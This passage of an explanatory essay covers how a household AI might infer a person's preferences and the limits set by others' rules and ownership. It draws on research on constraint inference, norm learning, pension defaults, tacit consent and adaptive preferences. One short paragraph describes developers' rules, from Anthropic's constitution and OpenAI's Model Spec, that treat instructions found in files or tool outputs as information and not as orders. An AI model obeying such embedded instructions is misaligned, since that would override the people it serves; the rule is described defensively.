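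A rule can also limit Alice and so change what her behaviour shows, as when her lease forbids her to paint her beige walls. Conversely, an observer can sometimes infer from people's behaviour which options they lacked.

### Inferring limits from what people avoid

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turned this into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a model of the environment, a known reward function and a record of the routes people took. It assumes that the probability of a route is proportional to exp(reward) if the route respects every constraint, and zero otherwise. It then looks for the constraints that make the recorded routes most probable.

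Adding a constraint that removes routes with a total probability of m makes each remaining route 1/(1 − m) times as probable. Suppose 40% of people crossing the living room would normally walk over a certain rug, but ten people in a row go round it. A rule against stepping on the rug makes those ten walks about 165 times as probable. If only 1% would normally have crossed it, the rule makes them only about 1.1 times as probable. The far-away vase was weak evidence for the same reason.

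The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out as many probable routes as possible without ruling out any that somebody took. Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything absent from the observed routes. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one small constraint at a time and stopping when the next one would hardly improve the fit.

The algorithm recovered most of the constraints from 100 routes through a simulated grid of 81 squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and that move would have been rare even without the ban. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but also marked three squares that were not part of it.

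For the second test, Scobee and Sastry had first learned the reward function from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. A robot in Alice's flat seldom gets such a comparison. If it doesn't know what people want, it can explain their detour around the rug by either a rule or a dislike of the rug's texture. The algorithm also requires every recorded route to obey the constraint, so if one careless guest walks across the rug, the robot can no longer infer that the rug is off limits. Later researchers built on this approach, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists its family of methods among the most extensively studied for environments where actions have predictable results.

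### Learning whose things are whose

Even a correct map of forbidden squares doesn't show why they are forbidden, and the robot needs the reason to know who could give permission. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that learns one common reason, ownership, and that ran on a two-armed Baxter robot. The system stores general rules (such as not throwing away anything that has an owner), permissions for particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than one because people can own things jointly.

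They point out that a robot can learn three things from a single interruption. When someone stops it from picking up a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!", it learns that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must leave the mug alone, and that it must do so because the mug is Casey's.

If somebody stops the robot from throwing away an object that it thought had no owner, the object may have an owner after all, or there may be a rule that the robot doesn't know. Tan and colleagues used a heuristic to choose between these explanations. If more than 10% of the permissions the robot has received conflict with its rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

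They tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and five blocks had no owner. The system had to learn three rules: never throw away an owned block, never pick up a block that belongs to the second person, and never collect a red one. When it knew every owner and received the permissions for half the blocks, the rules it worked out gave the right permission 94.5% of the time. When it received permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and ownership was uncertain, they were right 76.1% of the time. Assuming that everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time.

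In another test, the system learned while it worked and received a correction after each mistake. When it had to throw away every block it was allowed to, it made about 6 mistakes, compared with 15 for a system that assumed everything was allowed. When it had to collect the blocks, it also made about 6, compared with 8.75. By the end of the collecting task, its rules were 97.5% accurate, but its beliefs about ownership were only 34% accurate. The only relevant ownership rule concerned the second person, so the system received information about owners only for that person's blocks.

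So a robot can respect limits well even if it has little information about who owns most things. That helps Ben, but a robot that used the same ownership records to infer Alice's taste would do badly. The system infers owners partly from when each person last handled an object, but it learns rules only from what people tell it, not from how they treat each other's things, and it can't represent borrowing. *Whose Is This?*, the more recent household system, also uses how people share objects to infer who owns them.

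### Rules that everybody follows

Some limits come from shared rules rather than from any one person. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), simulated agents learn such rules by assuming that everyone else follows the same rules while pursuing their own wishes. If Ben carries his bottles down four floors instead of dropping them in the bin, he may just enjoy the walk, but if everyone in the building does it, a shared rule is a better explanation than every household happening to have the same unusual preference.

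The agents update the probability of each candidate rule with Bayes' theorem. Oldenburg and Tan tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river that gradually gets dirty, which slows apple growth. Three experienced agents followed five rules. For example, cleaners had to clean the river when it became too dirty, and farmers had to pay them in apples. A newcomer watched for 300 time steps and considered 68 possible rules, accepting any whose probability reached 95%.

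On average, the newcomer found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. It was far faster than systems that learn by trial and error, which can need millions of steps. When the experienced agents followed just one rule, the newcomer found that rule 57% of the time, and only 6% of the rules it accepted were real.

The newcomer inferred some of the false rules because certain situations never arose. The cleaners kept the river from becoming more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was dirtier than that, and sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden then. Similarly, if Ben always empties the kitchen bin in time, a robot might infer that nobody may enter the kitchen when the bin is overflowing. Other false rules were near-copies of real ones. The newcomer judged each rule separately, so evidence for one rule could not explain away the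 evidence for another that overlapped with it.

The newcomer also missed a real rule, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners. After 300 steps, it gave this duty an average probability of only about 0.4. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to infer that the duty didn't exist.

### Habits that look like rules

Language models might seem better prepared to learn rules, since their training data is full of etiquette. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 48 rules they were unlikely to have seen before, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Two AI agents discussed difficult exam questions and shared their reasoning with a newcomer, a small model, only if it followed the rule. If it broke the rule, they answered "No response." The newcomer could do better on the exam by working out the rule.

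The newcomer mostly failed when it had only a record of earlier discussions, even with a frontier model. It did better with an added component that studied the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's to match, though the results varied greatly with the type of rule.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. In one case, the real rule was to include a certain symbol, and the quirks were a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The component described all four as compulsory. In general, the better a system followed the real rule, the more quirks it copied. Components designed to pay attention to which messages the others had refused copied fewer quirks, but still copied some.

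Children also copy pointless actions, but research that Wynn and colleagues cite found that they do so less when copying has drawbacks. To see whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited replies to 200 words and added quirks that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Most models became much worse at both the exam and the rule. Both scores fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in these tests. Some of the 48 rules concerned length, so the word limit itself may explain part of the fall.

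A robot with this weakness could watch Ben hum while he puts raw meat on the bottom shelf of the fridge, and treat the humming as a house rule. To tell a habit from a rule, it should look at what happens when someone acts differently. Ben complains if Alice puts the meat on the top shelf, but he has never complained that she doesn't hum.

### One objective or many roles?

Some people would object to separating Alice's preferences from the limits at all. If Ben's bookcase matters because Ben cares about it, the robot could simply include his preferences:

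r(s, a) = w × r_Alice(s, a) + (1 − w) × r_Ben(s, a)

The sum could also include terms for the landlord and the neighbours. On this view, a rule such as "leave Ben's things alone" is a useful summary of what usually maximises the sum, and the robot may break the rule when doing so would clearly give a higher sum.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for such a sum in 1955. He proved that a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences if the group and each member satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

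Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. (Tan also worked on the ownership system and the orchard experiment.) They argue that an AI should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. They also argue that a rational agent need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, on which Harsanyi's theorem depends. They add that maximising a sum of everyone's preferences is computationally intractable, and that people have an incentive to misreport what they want. For example, if the robot protects the bookcase in proportion to how much Ben minds losing it, Ben has good reason to exaggerate how much he minds.

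Another reason for a household robot to prefer limits is that they require less knowledge. To include Ben's preferences in a sum with Alice's, the robot has to estimate how strongly he feels about the bookcase and compare that with how strongly she feels, which it often can't infer from a shared room. To respect his ownership, it only has to find out that the bookcase is his.

But a robot that follows a role's rules without knowing their purpose will handle unusual cases badly. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a compromise that treats rules as the stored results of agreements people have reached or would reach. The AI follows the stored rule in ordinary cases, but when circumstances change, it can ask what the people affected would agree to. For instance, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer matter once the emergency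 is over. The paper allows a personal AI to serve its principal's preferences, but not by severely or permanently harming other people or by preventing their AI agents from achieving their goals.

AI developers' rules combine parts of both views. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Anthropic asks Claude to still care about other people's wellbeing, but not to represent their interests. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not bargain on that side's behalf. It should treat instructions from non-principals as information, not as orders. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise give no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, files or tool outputs. Some of the Spec's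 limits, such as those on revealing private information, protect people who may not be part of the conversation.

Under rules like these, if Ben leaves a note on the bookcase that reads "Do not move", Alice's robot treats it as information that Ben objects, not as an order. His objection may be enough to make moving the bookcase off limits.

The constitution also compares fixed rules with judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution's warning that rules can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", and argues that an approach favouring judgement should in principle cope better when norms change.

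### Pointless rules and unjust ones

Judgement is hardest to apply to rules that seem pointless. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with many dress codes. The paper stresses that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke even the feathers, use only dark ones and keep the arrows warm. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI that learned arrow-making by asking what makes an arrow fly would leave out most of this. But the other villagers mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and a length of 2.3 metres, and he doesn't socialise with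 them. Their reaction shows that the details are rules and not just habits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help people find out whether the important ones still have support. In their simulation, members of a group gain from belonging only if more than half of the others punish rule-breakers. Members don't know what share of the others do this, but they learn something about it each time a rule comes up. A silly rule lets them learn without risking a serious loss.

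The researchers tested this with groups in which 60% of members were punishers but members were unsure of the share. When 90% of interactions concerned silly rules that were easy to uphold, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, keeping about 50 of their original 100 members on average. Where silly rules were rarer, the surviving groups lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members were already confident about the share, silly rules were only a burden.

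*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to reinforcement learning agents and found a similar benefit. Both results come from simulations, so they show that pointless rules can be useful, not that any particular rule is.

The distinction still matters when a robot can't obey every rule at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI that treats all the rules it sees enforced as equally important will compromise on all of them equally. If a pan catches fire, Alice's robot should ignore the house rule about wiping its wheels, but it should still shut the fire door.

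Unjust rules are a different problem, because they harm people. Suppose the residents of Alice's building expect cleaners to use the back stairs, and glare at any who don't. A robot that learned rules from compliance and disapproval would have excellent evidence for this one. But the evidence would show only that people enforce the rule, not that the robot should. Oldenburg and Tan note that agents who intrinsically dislike breaking norms can help sustain inefficient or even harmful ones. When their simulated agents started without any rules, many of the rules they came to share had no function.

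The negotiated standards that Tan and colleagues favour offer a solution, because the cleaners also have a stake in the rule and would be unlikely to agree to it. If Alice asks the robot to let her cleaner in at the front, it can do so without taking anything that belongs to the neighbours. The bookcase, however, belongs to Ben, even if Alice finds its size unfair. Still, a robot that decides for itself which norms are unjust has a lot of discretion, and its principal has an obvious motive to call inconvenient ones unjust.

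### What models do when norms and preferences conflict

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) measures how language models make such choices. Each scenario makes the model choose between a local norm and a personal preference. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest can wait for the host to begin or start while the food is hot.

Of the six main models tested, Mistral almost always followed the norm, and DeepSeek and Qwen usually did. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often, and OLMo was in between. Most models allowed preferences about identity, health or communication more often than those about comfort or convenience. The country in the scenario shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender.

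In some scenarios, the guest and the host both preferred to ignore the norm. This resembles the case where Ben says he doesn't mind losing the bookcase. If nobody else is affected, there is little reason left to treat the norm as a limit. Most models allowed the preference more often in these cases, but Mistral kept following the norm.

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Several models often chose the same answer as the majority, but they were poor at recognising which scenarios divided people. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24. Most of the six models were small, though larger ones showed the same broad pattern. The two fixed answers did not include asking the host.

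People agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country, so a robot that looks up the local norm for a shared flat may find a clear answer that Alice's neighbours would dispute.

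## Does living with an arrangement show approval of it?

Alice has lived with beige walls since she moved in and has neither painted them nor complained. Her robot knows that the landlord chose the colour, but it might still infer from her years of living with beige that she likes it. That would be a mistake if she has only acquiesced, which means leaving a feature in place without approving of it, because changing it is expensive, difficult, forbidden or hopeless, or because she hasn't thought of changing it. Endorsing the walls would mean approving of them, so that she would keep them even if changing them took no money or effort.

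### What an unpainted wall shows

Suppose for now that the lease allows Alice to repaint. Let g be what she would gain by replacing beige with the best other colour, and k the burden of repainting, including the money, the lost weekends and the smell of paint. She repaints if g is greater than k, so if she leaves the walls alone, we can infer only that g is no greater than k. She may endorse the beige, in which case g is zero or less, or she may prefer another colour but not enough to repaint, in which case g is between zero and k.

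How much the robot should learn from them depends on how many people who dislike beige would leave it anyway. Call that share q. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that Alice likes beige, and nobody who likes it ever paints over it, then finding the walls untouched raises the probability to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

If 90% of people who dislike beige would still not repaint, the new figure is 0.526, hardly different from the robot's starting figure. If only 10% would put up with it, the new figure is 0.909. If Alice had instead painted the walls green, the robot could be nearly certain that she didn't like beige, whatever q was.

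Rules and inattention can raise q, as money and effort do. If the lease forbids painting and everybody obeys, q is 1 and the walls are no evidence. If the landlord offers to repaint for free but only 30% of tenants who dislike their walls read his email, q is at least 0.7 and the robot's estimate can't go above 0.588.

It is also unclear how much the robot should learn from each extra year that Alice leaves the beige paint. If the same obstacle each year deters her from repainting, the robot learns no more from ten years than from one. If someone who dislikes beige has a new 10% chance of repainting each year, only about 35% of such people would still have it after ten years, and the estimate rises to 0.74. Most tenants are probably somewhere in between.

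How long a tenant expects to stay also matters, because a new colour is worth more to someone who will live with it for longer. If Alice would pay £40 a year to be rid of the beige and repainting costs her £150, repainting is worthwhile if she expects to stay five years but not if she expects to stay two. Leaving the wall beige at the start of a long tenancy is therefore better evidence of approval than leaving it beige near the end.

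### How much do people leave alone?

Economists have measured something close to q in workplace pensions and health insurance, where employers decide what happens to people who do nothing. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that changed how employees joined its retirement savings plan. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. It put 3% of their pay into the plan and invested it all in a money market fund, but employees could change any of this at any time.

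Among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months, 86% of those hired after the change were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired in the year before it. Of the employees hired after the change, 61% had exactly the package the company had picked for them, while only about 1% of earlier employees had chosen that package themselves. If the later employees, unprompted, would have chosen as the earlier ones did, an observer who took the package as a sign of preference would be wrong about nearly everyone who had it.

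The default also displaced choices people would otherwise have made. Madrian and Shea estimated that about 53% of new employees would have been contributing 3% if the default had only brought in people who would not have joined without it. In fact 65% were, and the extra 12% seem to have been people who would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. Similarly, Alice might have bought curtains she loved if the landlord had not already hung some.

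Passivity varied widely between employees. Among those earning less than $20,000 a year, 74% kept the whole default package, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. So q differs from person to person as well as from feature to feature, and a robot that used an average for everyone would infer too much from some people's inaction and too little from others'.

Inertia was only part of the reason employees kept the default. Madrian and Shea think many also took it as advice from the company. Someone who follows advice approves of the result in a way, but that approval depends on trusting the adviser. If Alice keeps the landlord's curtains because she assumes he knows what suits the windows, she may change her mind when she learns they came free with another flat.

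People are also slow to undo their own choices. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a firm that replaced its health plans and made its employees choose again. A year later, the prices of the new plans changed sharply, but employees who did nothing now kept the plan they had. Handel compared employees who joined in the year of the forced choice with those who joined a year later and had no existing plan. The two groups were nearly identical in age, sex, income and health spending.

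After the price change, 20% of the earlier group were in the plan that had become more expensive and 26% were in a similar plan that had become cheaper. Among the newcomers, 11% chose the first plan and 43% chose the second. The earlier group had actively chosen their plans only a year before, so their choices were good evidence of what they had wanted at last year's prices but much weaker evidence of what they wanted now. Similarly, Alice's desk may still be where she put it for a job she no longer has.

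### Does inertia wear off?

Later research suggests that defaults have less effect in the long run than the early studies implied. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) looked at nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. When they estimated the average effect as the early studies suggest, from the first year of employment and assuming that 85% of people accept the increases, they got 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% when they followed what people did over time, including what happened when they left the firm.

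Some of this fall came from job changes rather than from people overcoming their inertia. Employees often left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and they took out 42% of their savings in cash when they left. But people outside the automatic schemes also raised their own contributions over the years, and many of those inside refused the increases. Across 21 firms, an average of 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

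At Vanguard, a large company that runs such plans, acceptance was around 63%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the date of each increase may have been more noticeable to employees in their own sample. If so, the same default is better evidence of approval where people get a reminder that they can refuse it.

The researchers also found that most of the automatic increases would have happened without the schemes. Many employees who accepted an increase would therefore have arranged one themselves. Their individual records look the same as those of employees who simply didn't act, so the researchers could see the difference only by comparing whole groups.

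Defaults can also have large effects when people aren't careless. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which joining, leaving or adjusting a plan costs someone the equivalent of $250. New employees gain little from joining quickly, because they may leave the job before they can keep their employer's contributions. In the model, this is enough to explain why people who have to sign up join eventually but not right away, and why people who are already enrolled don't opt out. A modest k can keep many arrangements unchanged if g is small or people lose little by delaying it.

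### Learning from people who refuse the default

People who go against a default reveal much more about their preferences than people who follow it. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use this difference to recover preferences from choices that a default has influenced.

In an invented example, a landlord with hundreds of identical flats paints half beige and half green, then assigns tenants without regard to their taste. In the beige flats, 10% of tenants repaint in green, and in the green flats, 20% repaint in beige. It seems about 10% of tenants would have green walls wherever they lived, and about 20% would have beige. Of the 30% whose wall colour doesn't depend on the landlord, two-thirds prefer beige.

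The calculation needs four assumptions:

1. Which colour a tenant prefers does not depend on which colour the flat had to begin with.
2. The tenants in the two kinds of flat have the same mix of preferences and habits, as they would if the landlord had assigned them by lot.
3. Anyone who would end up with the same colour in either flat really does prefer it.
4. Nobody is contrary enough to repaint in green if given beige and in beige if given green.

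The other 70% of tenants would live with either colour. They presumably have preferences, but their walls don't show them. As far as the landlord can tell, the share of tenants who prefer beige could be anything from 20% to 90%.

Goldin and Reck's 2018 working paper analyses a real example, using Madrian and Shea's data on a company pension plan. In this sample, 49.1% of employees joined when they had to sign up, and 85.9% were in the plan when enrolment was automatic.

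| What employees would do | Share of employees | What they prefer, under the four assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Join even if they have to sign up | 49.1% | To be in the plan |
| Opt out if the company enrols them | 14.1% | To be out of it |
| Follow whichever default they get | 36.8% | Unknown |

Of the 63.2% in the first two rows, 77.7% prefer to be in the plan. The same may not be true of the people who follow the default, because Goldin and Reck found that groups of employees who were less swayed by the default also tended to like the plan more. When they assumed that passive employees had the same preferences as active ones of similar pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that about 71% of the passive employees wanted to be in the plan. When they assumed instead that people were passive because the decision mattered little to them, the estimate was about 56%.

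An observer can also use these estimates to judge whether a particular employee who has never signed up wants to be in the plan. Under the old rules, the employees who don't join are the 14.1% who want to stay out and the 36.8% who follow the default. Of this combined group, 51% would prefer to be in the plan on the higher estimate, and 41% on the lower one. So someone who has done nothing about the pension may be as likely as not to want one.

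A better way to learn what passive people want is to make refusing easier and see who starts to refuse. Goldin and Reck imagine an internet company that lets customers choose whether to share their data. At first, 75% of customers make the same choice whatever the default is, and 53% of those want to share. Then a change, such as simpler privacy settings, raises the 75% to 95%. Only a quarter of the customers who have started choosing for themselves want to share, so it would have been badly wrong to assume that they had the same preferences as the first group.

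Goldin and Reck point out that their method fails if people make the same mistake under every default. Someone who stays out of the plan because they can't resist spending the money now looks like someone who truly prefers to stay out. The method also fails if the default changes what people want. They doubt that employees at this company took the default as advice, because those who had to sign up did not move towards the 3% rate when the company made it the default for others. That is a fair argument about the contribution rate, but Madrian and Shea's suggestion about advice also concerned investments.

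A robot faces a harder problem because Alice lives in only one flat. The method describes groups, and it helps with a single person mainly by supplying a reasonable value for q. If Alice has kept the beige walls, the robot still can't tell whether she would have picked beige herself.

### Staying as consent

Philosophers have argued about the same inference, applied to governments, for over three hundred years. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke had to explain why people who never promised to obey a government should be bound by its laws. He answered that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. In Locke's view, owning land, taking lodgings for a week, or travelling freely on the highway is enough.

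Applied to Alice and her flat, the argument goes like this:

1. Alice is free to leave.
2. She knows the terms on which she lives there, and knows that staying counts as accepting them.
3. She stays.
4. Anyone who stays under these conditions consents to the terms.

It would follow that Alice consents. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

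In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume attacked the idea that people are free to leave their country. He asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages really has that choice. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to jump into the sea to get away. One might as well say, Hume wrote, that this man freely consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard. The man would stay whether he admired the captain or hated him, so q in the earlier calculation is 1, and his staying is not evidence of either attitude.

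Hume also argued that people can give implied consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and that most people, being born under a government, never imagine that it does. He thought the best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws. Alice saw the walls before she signed her lease, so she is more like Hume's foreigner than his sleeping passenger. But Ben came with the flat too, and she could hardly have known when she signed that he would later fill the living room with his bookcase.

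In the 1970s, the philosopher A. John Simmons set out when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a meeting announces a plan and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, everybody has consented, because they all know that this is the time to object, when that time will end, that objecting is easy, and that nothing terrible will happen to anyone who does. Merely living somewhere rarely meets these conditions. If Ben says at breakfast, "I'd like to put the bookcase by the window this afternoon, unless you mind," and Alice looks at the window and carries on eating, she has probably consented. If he moves it while she is at work, it is much harder to tell whether her silence that evening means she approves.

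Even when all the premises hold, consent is not approval. People consent to having teeth pulled without liking it, and they can approve of things nobody asked them about. Alice's signature on the lease may entitle the landlord to keep the walls beige, which would limit what her robot may do to them, but it doesn't show whether she would like the robot to look out for a flat with white walls. Even Locke thought tacit consent only made people subject to a society's laws while they stayed there, and that they needed to make an express promise to become full members.

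### Leaving, complaining and keeping quiet

Besides leaving or putting up with things, Alice can complain and try to improve them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this "voice" and leaving "exit", and described both as responses to a firm or organisation getting worse. Loyal members, he argued, are slower to leave and more inclined to argue.

A robot should therefore look for complaints as well as departures, and should treat silence as stronger evidence of approval when people who minded would have been more likely to complain. Suppose Alice's landlord answers emails and usually does what tenants ask, so that 60% of tenants who disliked the walls would have written to him. Her silence then raises the probability that she likes beige from 0.5 to 0.71. If he ignores every email, perhaps 5% would have written, and her silence raises it only to 0.51.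 A landlord who ignores emails may well receive fewer complaints than one who answers them, even though his tenants are more unhappy.

Exit also changes who is left to complain. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which had performed badly for years despite competition from lorries. He suggested that the competition had made matters worse, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have made the most trouble, had moved their goods to the roads. If Alice's building has a noisy lift and no complaints on file, the people who couldn't bear the noise may have moved out. The remaining tenants would then be less bothered by noise, on average, than the public, though some may still mind it.

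Loyalty makes Alice's case harder to judge. If she is fond of Ben, she may stay in a flat she dislikes, so her staying is weaker evidence that she likes it. On Hirschman's account, she should also be readier to complain, so her silence would be stronger evidence that she likes it. But many people complain less to those they are fond of, because they don't want to hurt them. A robot would have to know which kind of person Alice is, and could start by finding out whether she has ever complained to Ben about anything.

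### When the arrangement shaped the approval

So far, living with the beige walls has not affected whether Alice likes them. In a harder case, she sincerely likes them, and would say so in private, but only because she has had to live with them. This violates the first of Goldin and Reck's assumptions, because her preference now depends on the colour she was given.

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known account of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. An unconscious process, rather than a choice, makes the fox stop wanting the grapes, which relieves his frustration at not being able to reach them.

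Suppose Alice longed for a garden but could not afford one, and after two years in the flat she says that gardens are more trouble than they are worth. Elster's account distinguishes several ways she could have come to say this. She may have talked herself out of wanting a garden without noticing. She may have learned how much weeding a garden needs by looking after her sister's for a summer. Or she may have decided to make the most of what she had and come to love the local park. Elster thought that people who adapt deliberately tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, whereas the fox who calls the grapes sour lowers his opinion of what he can't have.

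He also pointed to a test for whether a preference came from a lack of options. Such a preference tends to change back when the options return, while what people have learned from experience usually stays learned. If Alice inherits some money and is looking at houses with gardens within a month, her contempt for gardening was probably sour grapes. If she is free to have a garden or not and still doesn't want one, at least her preference isn't the product of having no choice.

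Elster's argument gives an AI that sees Alice contented a reason to keep track of what she could have had. Her contentment is real, and the AI should not spoil it by reminding her about gardens every day. But it should not infer that she would turn one down either. If it searched for flats for her and dropped every one with a garden because she seemed happy without one, it would make a temporary limit permanent.

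Martha Nussbaum extends the argument to more serious cases. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The women there did heavier work than the men, earned less and were never promoted. Jayamma did not complain or think she had been wronged, because she saw this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that we cannot judge whether an arrangement is acceptable by whether people are satisfied with it. She proposes asking what people are able to do and be, using a list of central capabilities that includes bodily health, freedom from violence and some control over one's surroundings.

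On this view, if Alice has mould on her bedroom wall and says she is used to it, her robot should still count the mould as a problem. That seems right, since mould can damage her lungs whether or not she minds it. But the robot is now relying on a standard that doesn't come from Alice, and somebody has to decide what belongs on the list. Nussbaum limits the danger of imposing such a standard by aiming at capabilities rather than how people use them. A person who fasts differs from one who starves because the first could eat. The robot should therefore make sure Alice can have a dry bedroom, for example by telling her what the landlord has to repair, but let her decide whether to move out for the building work.

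In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader accepts that some preferences formed under bad conditions are bad for the people who hold them, and that others should treat them with suspicion. But she objects when helpers treat deprived people as if they could no longer think for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may not believe that she deserves less. She may depend on the marriage for her home and income, and have worked out that this is the safest way to keep it. She is then making a reasonable choice from a poor set of options, though it can look like a distorted preference, and taking away the option she chose could leave her worse off.

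In Khader's account, a person may also adapt to one kind of unfairness and fight another. Evidence that Alice has lowered her expectations about housing would therefore not entitle her robot to discount what she says about her job. Khader wants helpers to discuss possible changes with the people concerned and learn what trade-offs they face. An AI that infers contentment from the state of a room would miss most of these trade-offs. Alice may tolerate the mould because she couldn't find such a low rent anywhere else and a complaint might prompt the landlord to sell.

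Nussbaum and Khader would both have the robot notice the mould without letting it overrule Alice. They differ mainly in which mistake worries them more, and Khader's worry seems more pressing for a machine that has no experience of poverty and great confidence in its own inferences. One practical compromise is to store two notes, one recording that Alice says she is used to the mould and the other that the mould is a health risk, so that neither cancels the other.

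### Approval under pressure

People sometimes express approval they don't feel. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes people as weighing three things when they speak: what they would get from the outcome, how others will treat them for what they say, and the satisfaction of being honest. In a large group, one voice seldom affects the outcome much, so fear of other people's reactions can easily outweigh the satisfaction of being honest.

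People who share a flat may hide their dislikes to keep the peace, since they have to live with each other. Suppose Alice tells guests at a dinner party that she loves the armchair Ben talked her into buying, and that she would say so with probability 0.95 if she liked it and 0.8 if she didn't. Her remark raises the robot's estimate that she likes the chair from 0.5 to only 0.54. If she said the same thing with nobody else at home, and the probabilities there were 0.95 and 0.2, the estimate would rise to 0.83. But if Alice suspects that the robot repeats things to Ben, or that its recordings go to somebody, her private remarks may be no franker than her public ones.

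A statement against the pressure is far better evidence. If she tells the dinner party that she can't stand the armchair, there is little reason to think she secretly likes it. Goldin and Reck found the same asymmetry with defaults, where the people who choose against the default are the ones whose choices show what they want.

Pressure also makes agreement between people misleading. Kuran developed his theory partly to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. In one of his examples, ten people privately dislike a government, and each will oppose it openly once a certain share of the group does. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, but 10% is not enough for anybody else to join, so the other nine still look loyal. If the second person's threshold were 10% instead of 20%, that person would join,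 bringing the share to 20%. The third person would then join, and so on until nine of the ten were protesting.

An observer who judged by how loyal people appeared would have counted one opponent before and nine after, though only one person had changed, and only slightly. Each of the nine people who had seemed loyal was partly responding to the others, so they were not nine separate pieces of evidence. Similarly, if every resident in Alice's building praises the new entrance hall at the annual meeting, her robot should not treat this as dozens of independent votes for the hall, and it might learn more from how many residents use the back door.

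### Signs of approval

The robot can look for things Alice would do if she endorsed a feature but not if she merely put up with it. All of them take some effort, because she can't show that she values a feature if keeping it takes none.

Repair is one such sign. If the paint in the hall chips and Alice mixes a matching beige to cover the mark, she has gone to some trouble to keep the wall as it was. This shows only that she prefers an unmarked beige wall to a marked one enough to go to that trouble. It doesn't show that she prefers beige to green, and a tenant who wants her deposit back would do the same. Repair is more informative when nobody else requires it, as when Alice glues the handle back on an old mug that she could replace for a pound.

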